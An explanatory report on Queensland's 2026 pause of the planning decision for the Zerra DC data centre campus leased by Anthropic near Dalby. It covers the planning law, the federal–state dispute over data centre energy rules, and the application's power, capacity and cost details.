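# Queensland's pause on the data centre planned for Anthropic in the Western Downs

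## What Queensland decided, and the background to it

The Western Downs Digital Park is a data centre campus that the Singapore developer Zerra DC wants to build at Kogan, near Dalby, about 250 km west of Brisbane in Queensland, Australia. It would cost about A$32 billion and would give Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models, its first computing facility in Australia. On Friday 27 November 2026 Jarrod Bleijie, Queensland's deputy premier and planning minister, ordered Western Downs Regional Council not to decide the application for 60 business days.

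Bleijie has told the council to wait before deciding whether to approve the campus, but the decision is still the council's. His order, which planning law calls a direction, appeared in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal. According to The Queenslander's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026), Bleijie's reason was that the state needed time to assess the project against the "state interest", meaning the matters that the law lets a state government protect in a local planning decision, including electricity supply and water security. *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (Constantin, 2026) gives a second purpose, which is to let the state finish writing its framework for assessing data centres, along with rules that would move approval powers from regional councils to the state.

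The pause lasts 60 business days, so it cannot end before 19 February 2027, and the summer public holidays push the date back further. Bleijie said the government would keep working with the council on the assessment in the meantime. The council's mayor said it had no deadline before the order either. The order does not decide whether the campus will be approved, and the mayor, the developer, Anthropic and a local group opposed to the campus all welcomed it.

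### The parties

Bleijie is deputy to Premier David Crisafulli, who leads a Liberal National government. Western Downs Regional Council, under mayor Andrew Smith, governs Dalby and the surrounding rural district. The council is the "assessment manager" for this development application (a request for planning permission), which means it receives the application, runs the assessment and makes the decision.

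Zerra DC develops and operates large data centres across the Asia-Pacific region. It also plans to build a A$1.1 billion centre on a former Ford factory site north of Melbourne, according to Craze's *Zerra DC Files Plans for $32bn Data Centre Campus in Queensland’s West* (2026). The formal applicant for the Queensland campus is WDDP Pty Ltd, a separate project company. Large developments commonly use such companies to hold the permits, contracts and debts of a single project, so that lenders deal with that project alone. The Wambo Cattle Company owns the land and consented to the application, w.media reported in *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026). The campus would replace Wambo's 24,000-head feedlot, Craze reported.

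Macquarie Capital, an arm of the Australian financial group Macquarie, backs the development. In *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next*, the newsletter writer Sean (2026) names another partner, Australian Data Centres, which is backed by the property group Dexus. Anthropic is involved as a customer.

### Data centres, IT load and the anchor tenant

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data or run software for people elsewhere. In an AI data centre, most of those computers hold specialised chips that either train AI models or run finished models to answer users' requests. Running finished models is called inference. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* that a source told Reuters the Western Downs campus is for inference. The chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, so the building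 needs cooling equipment. It also needs transformers, batteries and backup generators.

Developers usually measure the size of a data centre by its IT load, the electrical power its computers draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A campus always uses more power than its IT load because of cooling and electrical losses. The Western Downs plan has four buildings of 360 MW each, or 1.44 GW in total. Each building would have more capacity than AirTrunk's whole SYD3 campus in western Sydney, which has a little over 320 MW and which its promoters billed in 2021 as the largest in the Asia-Pacific outside China. The four together would come close to the combined capacity of all data centres now operating in Australia, about 1.6 GW across 163 sites according to the Reuters figures that Constantin quotes.

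A campus on this scale costs billions of dollars before it earns any rent. Developers borrow much of the money, and lenders want to know who will pay the rent. An anchor tenant is the customer whose long lease makes the loan possible, because the bank can lend against years of promised rent from a named company instead of a guess about demand. The tenant gets space fitted to its needs without having to own land or buildings. But a developer that loses its anchor tenant may lose its financing too, and if the developer never gets planning permission, the tenant has a lease but no data centre. Leases at this early stage therefore tend to carry conditions.

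Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Crisafulli told the state parliament on 16 September 2026 that Anthropic had signed a deal that day. Sean says the lease covers only stage one and still had outstanding conditions in late November. Each stage is one 360 MW building, so if that is right, three of the four buildings have no named tenant. Anthropic hopes to start using the first in 2027. The direction makes that harder, because even approval on the first day after the pause would leave only about ten months of 2027 for construction.

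### Which government decides what

Australia has three levels of government, and the campus needs something from each. The council decides whether the site may be used for a data centre, and under what conditions. It does so under a state law, the Planning Act 2016. The Act also lets the planning minister direct a council about a current application in order to protect a state interest, according to the Queensland Government's *Minister's directions and notices*, and Bleijie used this power.

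The federal government's role comes from the national environment law, the EPBC Act, which covers matters such as threatened species and listed wetlands. A developer refers a large project to the federal regulator, the National Environmental Protection Agency, which decides whether it is a "controlled action", meaning one that needs a full federal assessment. On 25 November, two days before Bleijie's order, the agency decided that the campus was not a controlled action. Bleijie did not overrule that decision, which concerned the project's likely effect on nationally protected matters and did not settle whether Queensland's grid can carry the load or where Dalby would house the workers.

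In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the law would require large data centres to add at least as much renewable energy to the grid as they consume. The law firm Gadens expected the legislation to pass in early 2027. Queensland refused to sign a joint statement of energy ministers backing the federal approach, according to RenewEconomy's *Data giant says its happy with renewable mandate*. By the end of August the federal government had made an exception for the Northern Territory, according to The Point's *Six weeks after Albanese pledged renewable powered data centres* (2026). The campus could become subject to federal energy rules and state planning rules that did not exist when WDDP applied.

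### Impact assessment without a category

Queensland's Planning Act has two tracks for development that needs assessment. Under code assessment, the council checks a proposal against written codes, and the public gets no notice and cannot make submissions or appeal. Under impact assessment, the public gets notice and may make submissions, the council may consider any relevant matter, and people who made submissions may appeal against the decision to the Planning and Environment Court. They don't have to show that the project would harm them, because, as Gadens explains, a valid submission lodged in time is enough.

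The campus is subject to impact assessment. The council had received 598 submissions when the public submission period closed on 11 November, and 595 of them objected or asked for a delay, according to EconoTimes' *Queensland Data Center Plan Draws 595 Objections or Delay Requests* (2026). If the council approves the campus, several hundred people could have standing to challenge the approval in court.

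The track depends on how the council's planning scheme, its rulebook for land use, classifies the proposed use. Queensland has had neither a land-use definition nor an assessment track for data centres, so applicants and councils pick the nearest existing use in the local scheme, typically some form of industry or a research and technology use. New South Wales, by contrast, treats any data centre above 15 MW as State Significant Development and sets detailed standards for energy and water. Victoria's planning rules explicitly classify data centres as a type of utility installation.

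WDDP took the second course and applied for a "material change of use", the legal term for putting land to a new purpose, under the heading "Research and Technology Industry". The same application covers a temporary village for up to 1,500 construction workers and a concrete batching plant, each under its own heading. The zoning helps the applicant somewhat, because the site is in the Kogan East Special Industry Area, which the planning documents describe as a place for major industry that needs distance from homes and other sensitive uses.

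The borrowed category gives the council little help in judging how much electricity or water is too much for a data centre, because it sets no limit on either. The campus is also 96 times the size at which New South Wales would take the matter to state level. Gadens saw a legal risk as well, because without a framework made for data centres, a challenger can more easily argue that the decision-maker applied the wrong criteria. These are decent reasons for a state to step in, but they already applied when the application arrived in August. Bleijie acted about fifteen weeks later, after submissions had closed.

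The government had already dealt with one part of the problem. In June it introduced a bill to create "State strategic projects", a class of development for which ministers could speed up approvals and narrow the public's rights of appeal. Gadens wrote on 25 August that nothing in the bill would exclude data centres. Parliament passed it the next day with an amendment excluding commercial and research data centres, as McCredie and Meurling (2026) describe in *Queensland strategic projects Bill passes, excludes renewables and data centres*. To do this, the amendment added a definition of a data centre to Queensland law (a building or structure wholly or mainly for computing, data storage or networking). Bleijie told parliament that the exclusion would apply "whilst the government develops the right settings" under the Planning Act. Data centres could in theory still use an older route, in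 which an official called the Coordinator-General centralises the assessment of a major project, but none had yet done so.

### The main steps in 2026

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | The Queensland government introduces the State strategic projects bill | Gadens |
| July | Albanese announces the federal energy requirement for large data centres | Gadens |
| Late July | Queensland dissents from the energy ministers' joint statement | RenewEconomy |
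| 16 August | The council receives the application for the campus | Sean |
| 26 August | Parliament passes the bill and bars data centres from the fast track | McCredie and Meurling |
| Late August | Canberra makes an exception for the Northern Territory | The Point |
| 16 September | Anthropic signs its lease | Dunya News |
| 28 September | The federal environmental referral begins | Sean |
| 11 November | Public submissions to the council close | EconoTimes |
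| 25 November | The federal agency decides that the campus is not a controlled action | Sean |
| 27 November | Bleijie directs the council not to decide for 60 business days | The Queenslander |
| 1 December | Mayor Andrew Smith backs the direction | The Queenslander |

### Errors in the reports

Some widely available accounts of the pause get basic facts wrong. The Queenslander, carrying a report from the news agency AAP, puts the cost of the campus at "$32 million", but the correct figure is A$31.9 billion. The figure of A$14.5 billion, also in circulation, is valid and refers to the construction cost before goods and services tax in the economic assessment that WDDP filed with its application.

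The same report calls the pause a "60-day freeze" and a "two-month stay", but Constantin and Le Monde Informatique's *Australie : le projet de centre de données d'Anthropic suspendu* (2026) both give 60 business days. Counting calendar days would put the end of the pause in late January, about a month too early.

In reports of the September signing, Dunya News names Zerra DC as the developer and says that Anthropic will lease a data centre at the campus. Kanchwala also reports a lease, and neither describes Anthropic as having a share in the development. AAP, however, calls the campus a joint venture between Zerra DC and Anthropic, perhaps because the two companies issued a joint statement after the direction.

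The federal agency decided that the project needed no further federal assessment, so it did not grant an approval. AAP and MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) both write that the campus received federal environmental approval, which is incorrect.

The planned capacity is less clear. The main planning, economic and transport documents before the council describe four buildings and 1.44 GW. MacroBusiness gives 2.16 GW "across four 360 MW data halls", but four times 360 MW is 1.44 GW. The larger figure appears in an engineering report within the application, where w.media found a design for six buildings with an IT load of 2.16 GW and a total demand of 3.24 gigavolt-amperes (a unit for sizing electrical equipment, roughly comparable to gigawatts). At the same ratio, four buildings would have a total demand of about 2.16 gigavolt-amperes,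 so the figure could also describe the whole campus's demand on the grid, which is how EconoTimes uses it.

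## The dispute between Canberra and Queensland over energy rules for data centres, March to August 2026

On 23 March 2026, the federal government published a list of what it wanted from companies that build data centres in Australia. The list had no legal force. In July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he would turn it into law, and Queensland opposed the part about electricity. The two governments were still arguing when the application for the 1.44 GW campus reached Western Downs Regional Council in August, so the developer had to plan the campus without knowing which energy rules would apply.

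### The March expectations

The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) apply to new and expanded sites, but not to small "edge" facilities or to computer rooms that a company runs on its own premises. Under them, developers should secure new clean generation "and/or storage" to offset their energy use, pay their share of the cost of power lines, choose efficient equipment and be able to cut demand when the grid is under strain. They should also use efficient cooling and non-potable water where possible, pay for the water infrastructure they need, plan for drought and report their water use.

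On skills, the government wants secure, well-paid jobs, apprenticeships, and cooperation with unions and training providers. The national interest heading covers national security, control over Australian data, protection of personal information, and openness with the host community. Large-scale suppliers of computing power should also give Australian start-ups, researchers and non-profits access on favourable terms, and base engineers and researchers in Australia. Anthropic has committed to following the expectations.

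Federal regulators give priority to proposals that closely match the expectations. An energy-intensive proposal that does not match them loses that priority but can still be approved. The expectations do not change duties under existing law. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) pointed out that state and territory planning law governs development applications, so the expectations have practical effect only as far as each state adopts them.

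### How a data centre would become a "net generator"

On 8 May the federal, state and territory energy ministers wrote that data centres "should invest in additional renewable generation and firming" to offset all their demand. Firming means storage or dispatchable generation that covers the hours when wind and solar produce too little. Every jurisdiction except Queensland agreed, according to W.Media's *Australian ministers back push for new rules tying data centre growth*. The ministers' position was stricter than the March list, under which a developer could have offered storage alone.

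In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese (2026) promised to make the duty legally binding. Large new data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of their grid connections and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. He wanted them to be "net-generators, not net-users", though a data centre that exactly broke even would also comply. It would not have to generate the power itself. Underwriting a solar farm, for example, means promising to buy its output for years ahead, so that its developer can borrow against the promise, much as Zerra DC can borrow against Anthropic's lease.

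The energy ministers had asked the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules for the electricity market, to work out how such a duty could operate. The AEMC's *Data centre energy obligation* (2026) bases its design on an existing certificate, the Renewable Electricity Guarantee of Origin. A renewable generator earns one certificate for each megawatt-hour it produces, and the certificate can record which plant made the electricity and when. Each year, the owner of a new data centre would surrender one certificate to the Clean Energy Regulator, a federal agency, for each megawatt-hour the centre had used. Only certificates from new plants would count, though the AEMC suggested a temporary allowance for existing plants while developers build new ones.

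Annual matching leaves a gap, because a solar farm can produce enough electricity over a year but none at night. To address this, the AEMC proposed splitting the certificates by time of day, so that a data centre would need certificates from evening generation to cover its evening consumption. It also proposed that data centre owners prove to the Australian Energy Regulator, which polices the market, that they hold enough "firm" contracts to cover their load. These are contracts the buyer can rely on whatever the weather, such as an agreement with a battery operator.

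The AEMC's definition of firming includes open-cycle gas turbines, so the federal proposal had always allowed gas generation to cover gaps in supply. It was not eligible for the certificates.

An owner short of certificates would pay a penalty, perhaps double the market price for each missing one. An owner short of firm contracts would first get a chance to fix the problem. After that, it would face a civil penalty and join the list of customers that the grid operator cuts off early in a shortage. Losing power early could well harm an AI data centre more than the civil penalty would.

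These figures for a data centre that draws a steady 100 MW, cooling included, are illustrative:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in a year | 100 MW × 8,760 hours | 876,000 MWh |
| Certificates owed | One per MWh | 876,000 |
| Solar farm needed, if it averages 25% of its maximum output | 100 MW ÷ 0.25 | 400 MW |
| Certificates owed for the 14 hours outside the solar day | 100 MW × 14 hours × 365 days | 511,000 |
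| Penalty if the owner is 76,000 certificates short and the market price is A$20 | 76,000 × A$40 | A$3.04 million |

The 400 MW solar farm would satisfy a rule that counted only the annual total. If the rule counted day and night separately, the owner would still need 511,000 certificates for the dark hours, and would have to buy them from wind farms or install batteries and draw more of its power from the grid by day. Firming would be an additional requirement. If the regulator required firm cover for the full 100 MW and credited the solar farm with 5% of its capacity, the farm would count for 20 MW, and the owner would have to find the other 80 MW from batteries, hydro, gas or an agreement to reduce demand. At full power, the computers on the Western Downs campus would need 14.4 times as many certificates as this example, or about 12.6 million a year, excluding cooling.

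A weakness of the scheme is that an owner would not have to prove that a new solar farm depended on its money, so a farm that was going ahead anyway could supply the certificates. The AEMC expected the certificate price to rise until it brought forward enough new generation. That is plausible if demand for certificates exceeds the supply from projects already under way, but less so in the early years, when data centres would still be filling up and few owners would owe many certificates.

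Albanese said Australia would be the first country to bring these issues into a single national framework, though the energy duty on its own has precedents. According to the AEMC, Ireland requires large new data centres to meet at least 80% of their annual demand with renewable electricity generated in the country, after a six-year transition period, and Germany's requirement rises from 50% to 100% in 2027.

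### Why Queensland and the Northern Territory objected

The energy ministers met again on 28 July. According to W.Media's *Australian AI data centre framework faces state split over renewable requirements* (2026), a majority agreed to make data centres offset their demand with new renewable generation in the state or territory where they operate, unless that jurisdiction opted out. The AEMC had preferred to let owners buy certificates from wherever they were cheapest. Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed the offset rule, the market rules on firming and the plan for national legislation.

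Queensland's treasurer and energy minister, David Janetzki, said the state would not support "underdeveloped ideas that hand increased power to Canberra", as quoted in Argus Media's *Australian data centre green push on despite opposition* (2026). He had a point about the detail, since the AEMC left open how large a data centre would have to be before the rules applied, how much of its load it would have to offset and how much firm cover it would need. But Queensland had already declined to back the principle in May, before the AEMC had designed anything.

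Premier David Crisafulli wanted a "technology agnostic" framework, in which coal and gas would count alongside renewables as supply for a data centre. "We should choose the energy mix, not a minister in Canberra," he told the state parliament on 25 August, according to Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026). The Queensland government owns much of the state's heavy electricity infrastructure, so a rule that sent data centres to new wind and solar farms would steer large customers away from its own power stations. Crisafulli's government was still planning its own rules for data centres, covering social impact and community benefits.

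The Northern Territory gave Argus no immediate reason for its opposition, but it has backed shale gas development in the Beetaloo Basin, where one company plans a data centre precinct with 2 GW of gas-fired generation on site. Chief Minister Lia Finocchiaro later said that the territory had different energy needs.

The two sides also disagreed about household power bills. The federal government argued that whoever creates new demand should pay for new supply, because otherwise data centres and households bid for the same electricity and the price goes up. Crisafulli replied that data centres would help bring on more power and that prices could keep falling, according to the Kyabram Free Press article *Premier plays down data centre impact on power prices*.

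His reply works only if the coal or gas power is new. A data centre that pays for a new gas plant adds supply, so the remaining objections concern emissions and the price of gas. If it contracts with an existing coal station instead, it adds no supply and leaves less power for everyone else. The Climate Council's *Confirmation on renewable-powered data centres welcome, but risks remain* puts the increase in wholesale electricity prices from fossil-fuelled data centres at more than 20% over ten years. The council campaigns for renewables and did not name the research behind the figure, so the claim that prices would rise is more reliable than the size of the increase.

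Voters seem to favour the federal view. Lana Stockman, an AEMC commissioner, cited a July YouGov poll of 1,600 Australians for the Climate Council in which 82% said governments should make new data centres fund renewable generation and storage to match their consumption. She also noted the industry association's reply that its members already voluntarily offset about 70% of their energy use.

### Whether Canberra can override a state

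Stan (2026), in *Queensland and NT reject Australia's data centre energy rules*, wrote that the framework needed every state's support, which would have given Queensland a veto. The ministers went ahead with the preparatory work despite Queensland's objections, and Chris Bowen, the federal energy minister, soon made clear that he did not accept a veto.

In a speech on 5 August, Bowen warned that Canberra would override any state that tried to run a "race to the bottom", as Rintoul reported in *‘It’s on me’*. He worried that states would compete for data centres by offering weaker rules, and that the weakest rules would become the national standard. States could set stricter requirements than the federal ones, but not weaker ones. The next day he said Canberra would not "let one state or one territory dictate" to the others, according to InDaily Queensland's *Labor to fight Queensland’s ‘let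 it rip’ approach on AI data centres* (2026).

States have a reason to compete for data centres, though the benefit is smaller than the announced investment. Tim Toohey of the fund manager Yarra Capital estimates that imports, mostly chips and servers, make up more than 80% of the cost of a typical AI data centre, according to W.Media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026).

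The legal basis for Bowen's plan was not entirely clear. *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Dan Tehan, the opposition's energy spokesman, asking, "How is Chris Bowen going to nationalise this?" Australia's constitution gives the federal parliament no general power over electricity. Tehan suggested that Bowen might rely on the corporations power, which covers foreign companies and Australian trading and financial companies. The High Court read that power broadly in 2006, when it upheld a national workplace law against a challenge by the states. A valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it.

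On that basis, a federal law requiring data centre companies to surrender certificates looks fairly secure, because it would regulate the companies and not the state's power stations. The AEMC also recommended federal legislation for this part of the scheme. The firming duty is less straightforward because it would sit in the rules of the National Electricity Market, the grid that links the eastern and southern states. Those rules rest on a cooperative law that the South Australian parliament passes and the other states apply.

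According to PV Tech's *States will be free to add more rigorous requirements*, Bowen planned to use federal powers over the AEMC and the market operator to let new data centres connect only on terms consistent with the national framework. That approach could apply to Queensland but not to the Northern Territory, which is outside the market. Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026) thought it unclear whether Canberra could have overridden unwilling states, in *Nine governments, one rulebook*, a note from the law firm Clayton Utz. No court has had to decide the question, since there is no law yet to challenge.

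### New South Wales writes its own rules

New South Wales did not wait for Canberra. On 17 August, a day after the Western Downs council received the application for the campus, it announced the policy in NSW Government's *Nation-leading framework to harness NSW data centre investment* (2026). Developers that meet the state's guidelines get a commitment that the state will assess their projects within 75 days. To qualify they must meet performance measures under six principles:

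- high environmental and efficiency standards
- no net cost to consumers and communities
- funding for additional water and energy supply
- improvements to local infrastructure and amenity
- investment in future industries along the supply chain
- training and skills

As with the federal expectations, a developer who ignores the guidelines can still apply, but the process is slower. But New South Wales controls the planning decision as well as the incentive, and it added compulsory measures. It introduced legislation to make data centres pay for the network upgrades they need, and asked its pricing tribunal to review what they pay for water. Mansour and colleagues report that the state also plans to make compliance with energy obligations a condition of connecting to the grid, and that its transmission company already does this for several of those obligations. Because data centres need a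 grid connection, this condition could matter more than the 75 days.

New South Wales had more experience with data centres than Queensland. It had more than 60 operating or under construction, and another 19 projects, worth A$50.3 billion, in its planning system for major developments. Its framework shows that a state can welcome the industry and still ask it to pay for new supply. It is less clear whether developers will accept the price, because the framework was less than four months old in early December.

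### The National Cabinet agreement and what followed

On 26 August, Albanese took the dispute to National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the state premiers and territory chief ministers. Its agreements are not legally binding. The leaders agreed that Canberra would work with the states on "consistent mandatory standards" for data centres' use of energy, water and land, and would also back training, according to the statement quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *Albanese backflips on renewables for data centres*. The federal government would legislate in early 2027, and its law would complement state planning approvals without replacing them.

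The leaders' statement left out the requirement to underwrite new renewable generation. Albanese said the common position recognised that "all states aren't exactly the same". Crisafulli said the position would let Queensland use its own energy mix, and Finocchiaro welcomed recognition of the territory's different needs. Tehan said Albanese had "clearly been rolled". The Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank, thought the leaders had worded the statement so that each could claim a win, which left the rules unclear.

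Two days later Bowen gave an account that was hard to reconcile with Queensland's. He said the federal law would require "100% renewables backed by firming" everywhere, according to ESD News' *Bowen insists no ‘carve-outs’ in data centre legislation*. The one change he allowed was that a state-owned electricity company may apply for federal permission to supply a data centre if it believes it can do so more cheaply than renewables, as MinterEllison's *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery* (2026) records. The Australian Energy Regulator would assess the claim, but "the Commonwealth will decide that", Bowen said in Country News' *No carve out Labor clarifies data centre energy deal*. At least on Bowen's account, The Point's description of an exception for the Northern Territory is too generous, because the territory would have to apply case by case and could be refused.

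Queensland did not adopt Bowen's version. On 2 September state minister Dale Last was still presenting the agreement as a win that let data centres use existing power sources, according to 4BC's *QLD secures energy win for data centers despite Canberra pushback* (2026). The leaders' statement did not mention the energy source, so it was consistent with both versions.

Whether existing coal stations can pass the federal test depends partly on what "cheaper" means. An old coal station whose owner has paid off its construction costs may sell electricity for less than a new wind farm can, but still raise prices for other customers by committing its output to a data centre. Bowen also said that supply for data centres must not raise energy prices. Existing coal stations will have difficulty passing if the regulator applies that condition strictly, but may pass easily if it compares only contract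 prices.

The AEMC's design would apply to data centres that connect to the grid after the legislation commences. In its summary for ministers, the AEMC advises against making the rules retrospective. It estimates that the certificate scheme could operate about a year after the law is in place, and that the firming rules would take two to three years. Anthropic hopes to use the first of the four Western Downs buildings in 2027, so that building could be running before the duty takes effect, with the other three still to come.

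The duty would fall on the data centre's owner, not on Anthropic as its tenant, though the owner could pass on the cost through the lease. If the owner wanted to run the campus on coal or gas instead, only a state-owned electricity company could apply for the exception.

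## The application lodged in August 2026

WDDP asked Western Downs Regional Council for permission to put four data centre buildings, each with an IT load of 360 MW, on a cattle property at 1933 Dalby-Kogan Road, about 37 km north-west of Dalby. The property covers 725.5 hectares. The data centres would have about 195,000 square metres of floor space, which would take up less than 3% of the land even if it were all on one level. The rest of the land leaves room for electrical equipment, roads, a workers' village and a wide margin around the buildings.

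The feedlot on the property is still operating. *Anthropic taps a deep well of distrust* (Whiteman, 2026) describes an October visit with the mayor, Andrew Smith, to a site behind the feedlot, where 16,000 cattle were standing at feeding time. Craze writes that "thousands of hectares" of grazing land would change use, but the whole property is smaller than that. The loss of farmland later became one of the local objections.

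### The buildings and the stages

*Zerra DC Files Plans For Large Data Center Campus In Queensland, Australia* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes a first stage with one building of 36,000 square metres, a substation rated at 540 megavolt-amperes (MVA) and a battery-backed power conditioning system. Three more buildings of the same size, labelled 1B, 2A and 2B, would follow. The four buildings add up to only 144,000 square metres, so the total of 195,000 must include other structures or measure floor space differently.

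Power would arrive from the transmission network at 275 or 330 kilovolts (kV), through the campus's own switching stations. A switching station connects lines and lets operators disconnect a faulty one. Substations would step the voltage down to 33 kV, and underground cables would carry the power to each building. The batteries would steady the supply and cover short interruptions. Most data centres keep backup generators for longer interruptions, though neither w.media nor Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus* mentions any in describing the plans.

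The substation's capacity is 540 MVA, one and a half times the 360 MW that the building's computers need, which allows for cooling, losses and a reserve. Four such substations would total 2.16 gigavolt-amperes, so the 2.16 figure in some reports may well be the electrical supply to four buildings.

Real Estate Source treats the fifth and sixth buildings in the engineering report as a possible later expansion. However, the transport assessment gives 1,440 MW as the campus's "ultimate capacity", and w.media asked Urbis, the consultancy that prepared the economic assessment, which was right. WDDP has applied for only four buildings, so two more would presumably need new permission.

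Construction would take four to six years, based on assumptions the project team gave Urbis. If work began in early 2027, it would finish between 2031 and 2033, so Crisafulli must have meant only the first building when he said in September that the digital park should open in 2027.

The workers' village and the concrete batching plant would be used only during construction. The developer expects about 200 light-vehicle and 230 heavy-vehicle movements a day at the peak, including oversized loads carrying transformers and cranes. A private rail siding in Dalby, about 35 km away, could take some of the bulk material off the road if its owner agreed.

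### Why the developer chose Kogan

The developer's main stated reason for choosing the Kogan site is the electricity network. A load of several hundred megawatts is too big for the lines that supply farms and towns, so it has to connect to the transmission network. A long connection requires new towers and agreements with landholders, and often means years of delay. The Braemar transmission substation, which operates at 275 and 330 kV, is about 600 metres south of the site, and a 275 kV line already crosses the western part of the property.

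Several power stations are close by as well. The gas-fired ones include Braemar, Braemar 2, Darling Downs and Daandine, which is 1.6 km away. Craze also lists Kogan Creek, a coal-fired station owned by the state-owned company CS Energy. Power from these stations would travel a short distance to the campus, over fewer lines that might already be full. However, the stations sell into a shared grid, so being nearby does not reserve any electricity for the campus. Zerra DC also said the region was well placed to attract investment in renewable generation and batteries.

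The planning documents describe the area as an established energy and industrial district, and its zoning is meant to keep heavy industry away from homes. That distance presumably appealed to the developer, since data centres produce constant fan noise and a feedlot with room for 24,000 cattle already needs to be far from homes. The price of the land probably helped too. Having one owner for the whole site may also have helped, because WDDP did not have to negotiate with several landowners. The surrounding gas fields could be another attraction if the developer ever wanted to generate its own power.

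A campus this far from a large city would once have had trouble finding customers. *Australia's digital infrastructure challenge*, by the consultancy BCG, argues that a growing share of AI work tolerates delays in data transmission, so developers can build in regional areas. The delay from Kogan would be tiny in any case, because light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. A round trip to Brisbane over 250 km of fibre each way would take 2.5 milliseconds, while a chatbot's answer usually takes seconds. w.media reports that the AI computing companies Iren and Firmus have also moved towards sources of power and away from Sydney and Melbourne.

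The nearest town water main is about 15 km from the site, and the developer plans to cool the computers with air.

### Whether it would be Australia's biggest

WDDP's application describes the campus as Australia's largest. None of it has been built yet, but it appears to be the largest single campus planned in the country, and MacroBusiness also calls it the largest now proposed.

The nearest rival is at Cooke Plains in South Australia, where the developer Skylab has raised its planned capacity by half to 1.2 GW, according to w.media's *Skylab upsizes South Australia data centre to 1.2GW*. The Nightly's *Why data centre boom won’t help Australia with its productivity crisis yet* lists three more:

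- Project Ares in the Northern Territory, at 1 GW
- a Keppel project in Victoria's Latrobe Valley, at 720 MW
- the Goodman Group's Project Atlas in western Sydney, at 500 MW

Firmus, CDC Data Centres and the chip maker NVIDIA have announced a larger scheme, Project Southgate, but it covers several cities rather than a single campus. *Australia's AI Infrastructure Moment*, a blog post by Introl, which sells data centre services, puts it at 1.6 GW by 2028. The gas-powered precinct planned for the Northern Territory's Beetaloo Basin would have 2 GW of generation, but that figure is a poor guide to its IT load.

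Similar claims have been made about other data centres. In *Southern Hemisphere's biggest data centre gets the green light*, the New South Wales government called CDC's A$3.1 billion centre at Marsden Park in Sydney the biggest in the Southern Hemisphere. The government has approved that centre, but the Western Downs campus does not have planning approval.

Each Western Downs building would have about 36 times the capacity of the average data centre operating in Australia, which is about 10 MW based on the Reuters figures of 1.6 GW across 163 sites. The number of sites is uncertain. The Guardian's *Datacentres in Australia* (2026) counted 285 in July, and the two counts probably differ in which small facilities they include. This affects total capacity less, because small sites add little to it. *Australia data centre forecast flags phantom demand* (Tarre, 2026) reports an April estimate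 of 1.5 GW from the research firm DC Byte and the industry association Data Centres Australia. The campus's capacity would be at least 90% of either operating total.

The same forecast expects 3.2 GW by 2030, 1.7 GW more than in April. The Western Downs campus, Cooke Plains, Ares, Keppel's project and Atlas total about 4.9 GW. Even if nobody built anything else, the forecast increase would cover only about a third of that capacity. Tarre reports that the forecasters warned that developers do not build every early-stage project. DC Byte (2026) is the association's official data partner, so the warning is unlikely to come from a wish to understate the industry's prospects.

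### What the two costs include

Goods and services tax of 10% would raise the A$14.5 billion construction cost to A$15.95 billion. Real Estate Source describes the A$31.9 billion as the "reported value at full build-out" and does not specify what the A$17.4 billion beyond the original A$14.5 billion would buy.

The figures can be checked against other projects. The Nightly says the costs announced for Ares, Keppel's project and Atlas cover the building shell, substations and cooling, but not servers or storage equipment. *Built to scale*, by the law firm Allens, gives a general figure of A$1.5–2.0 billion to construct a 100 MW AI data centre.

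| Project or benchmark | Capacity | Cost | Cost per MW | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Downs, construction | 1.44 GW | A$14.5bn | A$10.1m | w.media |
| Western Downs, full value | 1.44 GW | A$31.9bn | A$22.2m | Real Estate Source |
| Project Atlas | 500 MW | A$5bn | A$10.0m | The Nightly |
| Project Ares | 1 GW | A$11.9bn | A$11.9m | The Nightly |
| Keppel, Latrobe Valley | 720 MW | A$10bn | A$13.9m | The Nightly |
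| Project Southgate | 1.6 GW | A$73.3bn | A$45.8m | Introl |
| General benchmark | 100 MW | A$1.5–2.0bn | A$15–20m | Allens |

The lower Western Downs figure works out to A$10.1 million per MW, in line with the three figures that exclude servers. It therefore most likely covers the buildings, substations and cooling, with tenants supplying the computers. It may also be too low, since Allens' range would put the cost of building 1.44 GW at A$21.6–28.8 billion.

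The higher figure is harder to explain. If it included all the computers, it should be even higher. W.Media reports that Tim Toohey of Yarra Capital puts servers and AI chips at around 70% of the cost of an AI data centre. If the A$14.5 billion is the remaining 30%, the full cost would be about A$48 billion. Two extra buildings wouldn't explain the figure either, because six at the same unit cost would come to about A$21.8 billion before tax. Data Center Map's *Western Downs Digital Park* also gives over A$31 billion for a campus of up to four phases, not six.

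The A$31.9 billion figure is exactly twice A$15.95 billion, the construction cost with tax. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have allowed the same amount again for equipment or counted the construction cost twice. The A$14.5 billion figure is safer to use because its scope is known, although the headlines used A$31.9 billion.

The only earlier financing that Oladimeji mentions is the US$127 million that Zerra DC obtained from Tata Capital for a data centre in Navi Mumbai, India. That is a little over 1% of the lower of the two sums, which helps explain why Macquarie's backing and Anthropic's lease matter so much to the project.

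### The promised jobs

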